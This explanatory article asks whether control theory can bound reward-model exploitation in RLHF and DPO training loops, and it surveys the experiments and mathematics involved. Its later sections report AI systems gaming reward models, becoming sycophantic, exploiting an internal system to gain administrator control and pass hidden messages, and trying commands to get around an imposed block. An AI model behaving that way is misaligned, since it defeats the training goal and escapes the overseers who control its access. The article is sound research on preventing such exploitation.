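# Can robust control theory bound reward model exploitation in iterative preference optimization?

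## What is the training loop, and what would a bound on exploitation say?

Preference optimization is the stage of training that adjusts a language model using people's judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgments, and then tune the language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates what people want, so the language model can earn high scores through the reward model's mistakes. The score then keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, a problem researchers call overoptimization, or exploitation.

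Iterative preference optimization repeats the procedure in rounds. Each round collects new judgments on responses from the model that the previous round produced, so the process is a feedback loop. Control theory already covers feedback loops designed from an imperfect model of the system. Robust control gives guarantees that hold for every system within a stated distance of that model, and adaptive control revises the controller as evidence comes in. The question is whether such guarantees can bound how much quality a language model loses to exploitation.

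### One round

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x. A round begins when developers sample two responses to each prompt from the policy and ask a labeler which is better. People find comparing responses easier than grading them. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still confidently pick the better of two.

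To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a number r(x, y), the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 percent chance. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model that outputs a single number instead of a next word. Developers fit it by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one.

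Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is the quality that people actually want, which nobody observes directly. The reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, and comparisons determine it only up to a constant for each prompt. A bound on exploitation therefore has to be about differences, namely how much better or worse the tuned policy is than the policy it started from.

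The last step of the round tunes the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E averages over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The reference policy π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model that began the round. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π, and it measures in nats how far the policy has moved. A policy that always gave a response to which the reference assigned probability 0.05 would sit log 20, or 3.0 nats, away. The KL weight β is the price of a nat in units of reward, and its inverse η = 1/β is the update strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for charging this price: the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

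The problem has an exact solution:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove this by rearranging the objective for a single prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π is π_β, so π_β is the unique maximum.

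Suppose a medical question has three possible responses. A is curt, B is careful, and C is long and confidently wrong. Labelers tended to prefer detailed answers, and the reward model learned to treat length as a sign of quality, a failure that Zhao describes. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.50 · e⁰ = 0.50, 0.45 · e¹ = 1.22 and 0.05 · e² = 0.37. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.09, gives the third row of the table.

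| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.71 |

The proxy reward rises with each row. The true reward rises a little while probability moves from A to B, then collapses as most of it moves to C. Experiments with real reward models also show this pattern. Developers can see or estimate every column except the last.

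A real language model has too many possible responses to enumerate, so developers approach the optimum with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in limited steps. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training with a proportional controller, a standard device in control engineering, and that later practice moved to a small fixed value. Some 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the KL penalty. Lambert connects the penalty's declining role to the wider use of rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to overoptimization. The penalty still matters where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences.

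### Direct methods

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

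−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, the minimizer is the same policy that a separate reward model and a perfect optimizer would produce. Reward error remains, however, because β log(π/π_ref) is an implicit reward model, and limited data can make it inaccurate too.

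Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also found that if every label prefers y₁ to y₂, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and DPO drives the probability of y₂ to zero whatever the value of β. Such unanimity is common in small samples. When 80 percent of people prefer y₁, three labels will all favor it about half the time. In a test with three responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO converged on one response at every β they tried.

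Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss with a finite target. For each labeled pair, the target is a rise of 1/(2β) in the log-odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference. With two responses, a reference that favors neither, and unanimous labels, DPO puts probability 1 on y₁ for any β, while IPO puts 0.62 on it at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. β therefore still controls the policy under IPO, as any guarantee that relies on the KL penalty requires. They also acknowledge that separate reward models avoid the infinite gap in practice because they underfit unanimous labels.

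### When the rounds repeat

In a single round, developers train the reward model on responses from the old policy, then use it to score responses from a new one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how this process repeats. In round k, developers sample pairs of responses from the policy that round k − 1 produced, collect labels, combine them with earlier data, train a fresh reward model, choose a starting policy and optimize it against that model.

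The loop can correct the reward model's errors because it samples new data from the updated policy. In the medical example, about 45 of every 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy compare B with C, while about 420 do under the policy at β = 0.5. Labelers now repeatedly prefer B to C, and the next reward model can learn from those labels. But this correction comes only after the policy has begun to favor C.

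The reward model also changes, in a way that depends on the developers' choices. They can train it on the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample of fixed size. They can then optimize the policy against the newest reward model alone, the average or minimum score across all the reward models so far, or a single network made by averaging those models' weights.

The reference stays fixed if the developer starts every round from the original fine-tuned model, but it is refreshed each round if the developer continues from the latest policy and measures the penalty from there. With a refreshed reference and perfect optimization, the exponential factors multiply, so after K rounds the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp((r₁ + … + r_K)/β). If the reward model never changed, K rounds at β would equal one round at β/K. In the medical example, eight rounds at β = 2 would then produce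 the result in the bottom row of the table, although no single round moves the policy more than about 0.05 nats from its own reference. With a fixed reference, the same eight rounds would produce the result in the row for β = 2.

### The vocabulary of control

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines feedback as a situation in which systems influence each other and so must be analyzed together. Feedback can make a system resilient to outside influences, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway behavior.

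A heated room illustrates most of the control theory terms. The plant is the system being controlled, here the room and its radiator. The sensor is the thermometer, and the controller is the thermostat's rule for turning a reading into an action. Suppose that once an hour the thermostat adds one unit of heat for each degree by which the room is too cold, that each unit warms the room by half a degree over the next hour, and that no heat carries over from earlier hours. Someone then opens a window and leaves it open, which lowers the temperature by 2 degrees. Hour by hour, the room is 2 degrees too cold, then 1, then 1.5, then 1.25, and it settles at about 1.33. Each swing is half the size of the last. That factor of 0.5 is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop. If the loop gain in this room were above 1, the swings would grow.

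An engineer seldom knows the radiator's exact strength, but may know, for example, that it lies between 0.25 and 0.75 degrees per unit. The rooms in that range form an uncertainty set, and robust control seeks a controller that works for every room in it. The thermostat above does, because its loop gain never exceeds 0.75. A thermostat that reacted twice as strongly would not, because its loop gain could reach 1.5. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, add that such a guarantee is conservative to the extent that the set includes systems that could never occur.

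The stability margin is the amount by which the loop can change before it stops settling. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, measure it as a gain margin and a delay margin. The gain margin is the largest factor by which one can multiply the controller's action without the loop becoming unstable, and the delay margin is the longest measurement delay the loop tolerates. The room with the half-degree radiator has a gain margin of 2. Turchetta and colleagues also cite the classic result that a controller can be optimal for its model and still be arbitrarily close to instability.

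The small-gain theorem extends this reasoning to loops with an unknown part. If the known and unknown parts are each stable by themselves and the product of their gains is below 1, the whole loop is stable, because a signal shrinks each time it travels around the loop. Dahleh and colleagues prove the linear case and a converse, which says that if the known part's gain is too large, some unknown part of the permitted size will destabilize the loop. They leave the nonlinear version as an exercise, but preference optimization would need that version because the policy depends on the reward through an exponential. The theorem can also fail to certify a stable loop, because it uses only the sizes of the two parts and not what an engineer knows about the direction or structure of the error.

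A Lyapunov function can also prove that a system settles. It is a quantity that is never negative and that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. For the room, the squared distance from the resting temperature works, since it falls to a quarter of its value every hour. The room's update is also a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting temperatures closer by a fixed factor. Within a single round of preference optimization, KL(π ‖ π_β) is a Lyapunov function, because the rearrangement by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows that every training step that raises the objective lowers it. Driving this quantity to zero does not guarantee a high true reward. At β = 0.25 in the medical example, it falls to zero while the mean true reward falls to −0.71.

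Adaptive control changes the controller while the system runs. An adaptive thermostat would estimate the radiator's strength from how the room responds each hour and revise its rule. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons resembles this.

### The loop as a block diagram

In each round of the training loop, the current policy generates pairs of responses to prompts. Labelers compare the responses in each pair, and their judgments reflect the true reward plus noise. The loop fits a reward model to these comparisons. An optimizer, with β and the reference policy as its settings, then uses the reward model to produce a new policy, which replaces the old one. The policy also has a mean true reward, but nobody can measure it, so it doesn't feed back into the loop.

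The optimizer is most naturally seen as the controller, the policy and its responses as the plant, and the labelers and reward model together as the sensor. One can also treat reward error as uncertainty in the plant, and the choice affects which theorems apply.

The diagram has a fast loop inside a slow one. In each round, Wolf and colleagues run 6,000 PPO steps against a frozen reward model, with no new comparisons. With respect to people's preferences, the loop is therefore open during those steps and closes once per round.

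### Four tests of a usable guarantee

A bound on exploitation would start from an uncertainty set U, a set of reward functions that contains the true one. It would then state that for every reward function r in U, after K rounds,

(mean of r under π_K) ≥ (mean of r under π₀) − ε,

with a number ε that developers can compute. Plenty of theorems resemble this without being of much use, and four tests help to tell which are.

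The guarantee has to cover true reward, not only convergence. Suppose the window is shut, but sunlight on the thermometer makes it read 3 degrees too high. The loop gain is unchanged and the room still settles, but at one degree below the target. A small-gain or Lyapunov argument would correctly certify this loop as stable.

Developers must also be able to check the assumptions with the data they have, which are comparisons, reward scores and their models' probabilities. They do not know the true reward of every possible response, so they cannot confidently apply a theorem that assumes the reward error is small everywhere. Averages are easier to estimate but can mislead. In the medical example, the reward model is exactly right about A and B and wrong by 3 about C. Under the reference policy, its average error is only 0.15, and it correctly ranks 83 percent of the sampled pairs in which the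 two responses differ. Under the policy at β = 0.25, its average error is 2.57.

The bound must also be tight enough to be useful at the KL divergence that training reaches. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the mean of a quantity confined to a range of width R changes by at most R · √(KL/2). True reward in the example runs from −1 to 1, so R is 2. At 0.05 nats, the inequality guarantees a mean true reward of at least about 0.09, which is useful. At 2.25 nats, it guarantees at least −1.72, which is correct but uninformative because no response has a true reward below −1. The bound becomes uninformative at about 1 nat.

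Finally, the guarantee must still hold after developers retrain the reward model. A bound for one frozen reward model does not apply to its replacement unless the theorem limits how the error can change between rounds or developers recheck the theorem's assumptions each time. Separate guarantees for each round are not enough, because small permitted changes in the policy can compound. If retraining failed to correct the error about C, all eight refreshed-reference rounds would satisfy a limit of 0.06 nats per round, even though together they take the mean true reward from 0.40 to −0.71.

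## How does exploitation grow in experiments?

To plot true reward during training, researchers simulate the people whose judgments define it. They treat the score of one large reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Since the gold model can score any response at any time, researchers can measure the values in the last column of the table in the medical example.

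### One reward model, one round

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first extensive measurements of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and the proxies trained on up to 90,000 of those pairs. Gao and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the gold score had a standard deviation of 1.

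They optimized against each proxy using both PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is only 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

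best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the method and the proxy. (They call them α and β, but their β is not the KL weight.) The constant a sets how steeply the gold score climbs, and b sets how soon it turns. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The table follows from the formulas and holds for any a and b.

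| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of peak gain left, best-of-n | Share of peak gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

A developer who overshoots the peak by a factor of two loses little, so a useful bound need not locate the peak exactly. Both formulas let the true reward fall without limit, which is impossible if that reward is confined to a range. The reinforcement-learning formula also has infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues do not trust it for very small distances. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

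With larger proxies, the gold score peaks later and falls more gently. In the reinforcement-learning runs, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a hardly changed. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on four times as much data helped a good deal, but making four passes over the same data did not help. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

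Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score would slow the rise in the gold score but not make it fall. Suppose the noise had the same variance as the gold score. Choosing responses by proxy score would then select for quality and noise equally, so each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that length no longer goes with quality. A bound that treats reward error as noise of this kind will predict the slower rise in the gold score but not its fall.

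Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is a problem for any guarantee based on β. When they varied the penalty, with policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters, a higher penalty gave more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in gold reward. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would have. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, β protects true reward only by limiting how far the policy moves.

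No single number of nats is safe for every method. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of the post-training course that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n for a curve of the same shape. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or true reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

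Direct methods such as DPO overoptimize too, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven KL weights. In place of the gold model, GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

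The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose constraint did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than the other methods did at the same setting, and at 6.9 billion parameters it hardly overoptimized. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost at once. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the fit is not evidence for the logarithm in particular.

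The cause is that the loss does not fully constrain the policy. For example, a prompt might have three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, to which the reference gives equal probability, and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. DPO's loss is lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, whatever their total probability. A policy that splits all the probability between them therefore fits the labels no better than one that puts nearly all of it on y₃, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny part of the possible responses, so many responses are unjudged, like y₃. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

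Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether developers could predict exploitation from how accurately each policy's implicit reward ranked labeled pairs. Among models of the same size, they found no discernible relationship between this accuracy and the policy's win rate. Ranking accuracy is easy to measure, but it would be a weak basis for a guarantee.

### Four rounds

Everything so far concerns a single round. Gao and colleagues also calculated what repetition ought to do. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, retrain the reward model before each, and suppose that every round follows the same curve from a fresh start and that the distances add up. The final gold score is then

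d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

which exceeds the one-round score by b · d · log k. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, a single round peaks at 1.85 standard deviations of gold score and is back at zero by 403 nats. Four rounds of 25 nats each cover the same distance, and by the formula they end at 6.96. A number that large mostly shows how generous the assumptions are, since retraining would have to restore the whole early climb every time. Gao and colleagues left them for others to test.

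Wolf and colleagues ran the loop with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback. They ran four rounds for each version of the loop and repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds. Every 300 training steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

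The policies in these runs move very far from the reference policy. The KL weight was 0.0001, so the penalty for a divergence of 200 nats was only 0.02 units of reward. Responses had at most 256 tokens (word fragments), so 200 nats is an average of at least 0.78 nats per token. At 200 nats, Pinsker's inequality bounds the change in mean reward by ten times the reward's range, which is uninformative because the mean can't change by more than the range.

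In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. It became negative, lower than the score of an average response from the starting model. By the fourth round, every version that restarted the policy from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. Retraining on fresh comparisons can therefore correct exploited errors in practice, as it could in the medical example.

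Pooling all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats and had already appeared by the second round. Some of that lead may be due to the small amount of data. Each round had 1,000 comparisons, which is below the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, while four pooled rounds are above it. A laboratory with 100,000 comparisons in its first round might gain less from pooling. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. These models had no more data than the first round's model, but a different policy had written the responses they were trained on.

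How the loop combined successive reward models made less difference. Averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, using the average or minimum score worked better and came close to the results of pooling. This matters for the later question of whether a set of reward models can support a guarantee.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, not just the averages. They standardized the scores and measured how far apart the two distributions were using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round the discrepancy grew again at high KL divergence, and it grew fastest in the first round. The proxy thus kept drifting from the gold model in the region where the policy ended up, even when the averages looked close. The measure can understate the disagreement because it compares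 how often each score occurs and ignores which response received it. A proxy could therefore match the gold distribution perfectly and still rank the responses wrongly.

Improvement flattened after about three rounds. The formula of Gao and colleagues also predicts shrinking gains, since log k grows by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because in the best version of the loop the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, so distances did not add up as the formula requires. Gains shrank in that version because the proxy had moved closer to the gold model, leaving less to correct. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version tested.

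The choice of starting policy had the most serious consequences. Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust option, and starting from the previous round's policy was the worst. The carried-over policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero through the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round when the preference data was sampled the same way, so the difference came from the starting policy. The carried-over policies had also lost much of their randomness, which leaves later training few alternatives to reinforce.

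Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise that starts each round with weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. Results improved steadily on average, and more so with larger proxies, but seeds that had badly overoptimized did not recover. An average over seeds can therefore satisfy a bound that individual runs violate, which matters because a developer usually has only one run.

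In control terms, the loop's state consists of the policy and the accumulated comparisons. If the policy is restarted each round, a guarantee only has to cover one round of optimization against the latest reward model. If the policy is carried over, the guarantee also has to cover everything that went wrong in earlier rounds. However, restarting discards the previous round's progress, which the policy then has to relearn within a single run.

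### Larger models

A policy of 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and newer experiments show which of these findings hold at larger scales. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design to find out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons.

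Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and supposes that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons, the mean gold reward can then rise by at most

s · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

however cleverly one uses the data. If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6, and the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations. Moving further than 7.6 nats cannot raise it. In the experiments the best achievable gold score did grow roughly as √log M. For the smallest proxy that curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, against 80.3 percent for growth as √M, though plain log M did almost as well at 99.0. Data therefore buys improvement slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 percent.

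This theorem limits the gain but not the loss. To show that the ceiling is nearly reachable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the labels. With this proxy, the mean gold reward equals the mean proxy reward on average for every policy that learns from those labels, so overoptimization cannot occur. Trained reward models fall short of this ideal, and that difference causes the collapse. The theorem also requires developers to choose all the pairs without knowing the rewards. Iterative training breaks that condition because each round's pairs depend on earlier labels. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples and did not train a policy.

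Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their proxies were language models of up to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and picked the better one, and a 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model. The training used an online form of DPO, in which each update compares fresh responses from the current policy. The proxies stayed frozen, so only the policies learned from this on-policy data.

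Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only the verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on the verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings. Similarly, within one judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2 percent accuracy produced better policies than a later one with 82.3 percent. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests a likely reason, which is that the result of training depends much more on the proxy's accuracy among the best responses than on its overall accuracy. A bound based on average reward error would rank these judges in the wrong order.

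Two results from Raychev and colleagues appear to disagree with Gao and colleagues. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion policy at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training, at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly changed the peak, but they located it by KL divergence rather than training step and compared only two sizes. Raychev and colleagues also got the highest gold rating with the lowest KL weight they tried, 0.002, and less than a third of that rating with the highest weight, 0.1. These policies seem to have stayed within about 1 nat of the reference, though the recorded KL values are smoothed and approximate. In that range, the gold rating is still rising with KL divergence, so a stronger penalty only reduces the improvement.

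Their stories also expose a weakness of the whole design, since the gold model can have exploitable errors too. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the top-rated policy began with the same line. When a different large model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, or about half. Where the proxy shares the gold model's errors, the experiment records exploitation as progress. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their own work. Simulated studies count only the errors that arise between the labels and the proxy, so they are likely to understate the loss of quality that people would notice.

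Experiments with many kinds of reward have found the proxy score rising while quality stagnates or falls. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw this pattern in clinical counseling and creative writing, where the exploiting habits spread to most responses and even into the model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. To counter these habits, Guerreiro had a language model look for them during training and write penalties against them. The penalties still helped after Guerreiro retrained the reward model on the habits found this way, so one retraining had not fixed every flaw. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for judges that score answers against a checklist, with policies of up to 8 billion parameters, and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it for a 2-billion-parameter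 model that works with images.

The timing of exploitation carries over much less well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs with 27-billion-parameter judges biased toward certain wording or self-praise. Exploitation began at widely different steps, and it did not appear in two settings. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward through reinforcement learning alone. Constants fitted to small runs are therefore a poor basis for a numerical guarantee on a large one. The findings about repeated rounds have been tested even less at scale, since neither Aouad and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues retrained the proxy between rounds.

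### What laboratories report

Laboratories have real users and much larger models, but they mostly publish incidents rather than curves. The best-known case involving a learned preference reward is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to Lambert, who draws on OpenAI's account, the update added a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning this signal overpowered the main rewards, and the model came to validate nearly anything a user said. The new version did well on benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Some expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it three days later. The raters' own judgments were part of the problem. A gold-model experiment cannot reproduce that, because it defines the labeler's judgment as correct.

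A second OpenAI case was a full feedback loop. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins excessively. A reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it mentioned the creatures more often, and OpenAI then used those models' outputs to fine-tune new ones. The damage was slight, but this kind of loop can make restarting from the supervised model ineffective. Restarting worked for Wolf and colleagues because their supervised model was clean, but it brings the error back when the supervised training data include outputs that exploit the reward model.

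Developers without a gold model can still measure part of the gap. Lambert notes that Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized a policy against one model, and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model. This comparison doesn't detect mistakes that both halves of the data share, such as a general preference for flattery.

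Most recent reports concern rewards from programs that grade code or check answers, which are not learned reward models but are also proxies that training can exploit. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months during training exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. The Qwen team at Alibaba blocked certain actions on GitHub and saw its agents try other commands to get around the block. In both cases the developers corrected one error and further optimization led to another, so guarantees that assume each round of correction leaves less to exploit would need evidence for that assumption.

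Anthropic's staff expect reward hacking in reinforcement learning to become harder to reduce. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that this gets more difficult as models advance, and that it was fixing or removing training environments that reward misaligned behavior. Qi, Wright and colleagues, in a post about a model they deliberately trained to seek reward, write that it also gets harder with very large amounts of reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested exploited flawed task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. But Rogero's review finds conflicting results on whether more capable models do so more often. Two of the comparisons it cites mostly show an increase with capability, and a third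 shows a decrease.

The harm can also spread beyond the task where the exploitation occurred. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. A bound on the mean true reward over the training prompts would not cover that harm.

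## Is reward-model error like an uncertain plant or a faulty sensor?

The block diagram of the training loop did not specify whether reward error belongs in the sensor or the plant. The choice matters because feedback can compensate for large uncertainty about the plant but very little error in the sensor.

### What feedback corrects

Take the thermostat again, and let y be the room's temperature (in this section only, y is not a response). The thermometer adds an error n to the true temperature, and a disturbance d, such as an open window, shifts the temperature directly. The controller and the plant together turn each degree of measured shortfall into L degrees of warming. Once the loop has settled,

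y = L · (target − y − n) + d.

Collecting the terms in y and dividing by 1 + L gives

y = T · (target − n) + S · d, where T = L/(1 + L) and S = 1/(1 + L).

Schuster's robust control course, *ME 450* (2023), derives the same formula for plants with many inputs and outputs. S + T = 1 for any L. In the room from the first section, L is 0.5, so S is 2/3 and T is 1/3. These values explain why the room lost 1.33 degrees to the open window and 1 degree to sunlight on the thermometer. A larger L would reduce the window's effect, but it would also bring T closer to 1, so more of the thermometer's error would affect the room.

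Feedback greatly reduces the effect of errors about the plant, but not of errors in the sensor. Suppose an electronic amplifier has a loop gain of L = 100. If its plant is 10 percent stronger than the designer thought, the output rises by 0.09 percent. If its sensor reads 10 percent too high, the output falls by 9 percent. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists both that feedback makes good systems from bad components and that it feeds measurement noise into the system.

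Engineers can accept this trade-off because L usually depends on how fast a signal changes. *CS*, a set of lecture slides by Lanari, compares T to a low-pass filter. T is close to 1 for slow signals, so the output follows the target, and small for fast ones, so rapid measurement noise is mostly filtered out. But if a thermometer always reads 3 degrees too high, its error is constant, which makes it the slowest signal possible, and the loop follows it as closely as it follows the target.

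### Stable and wrong

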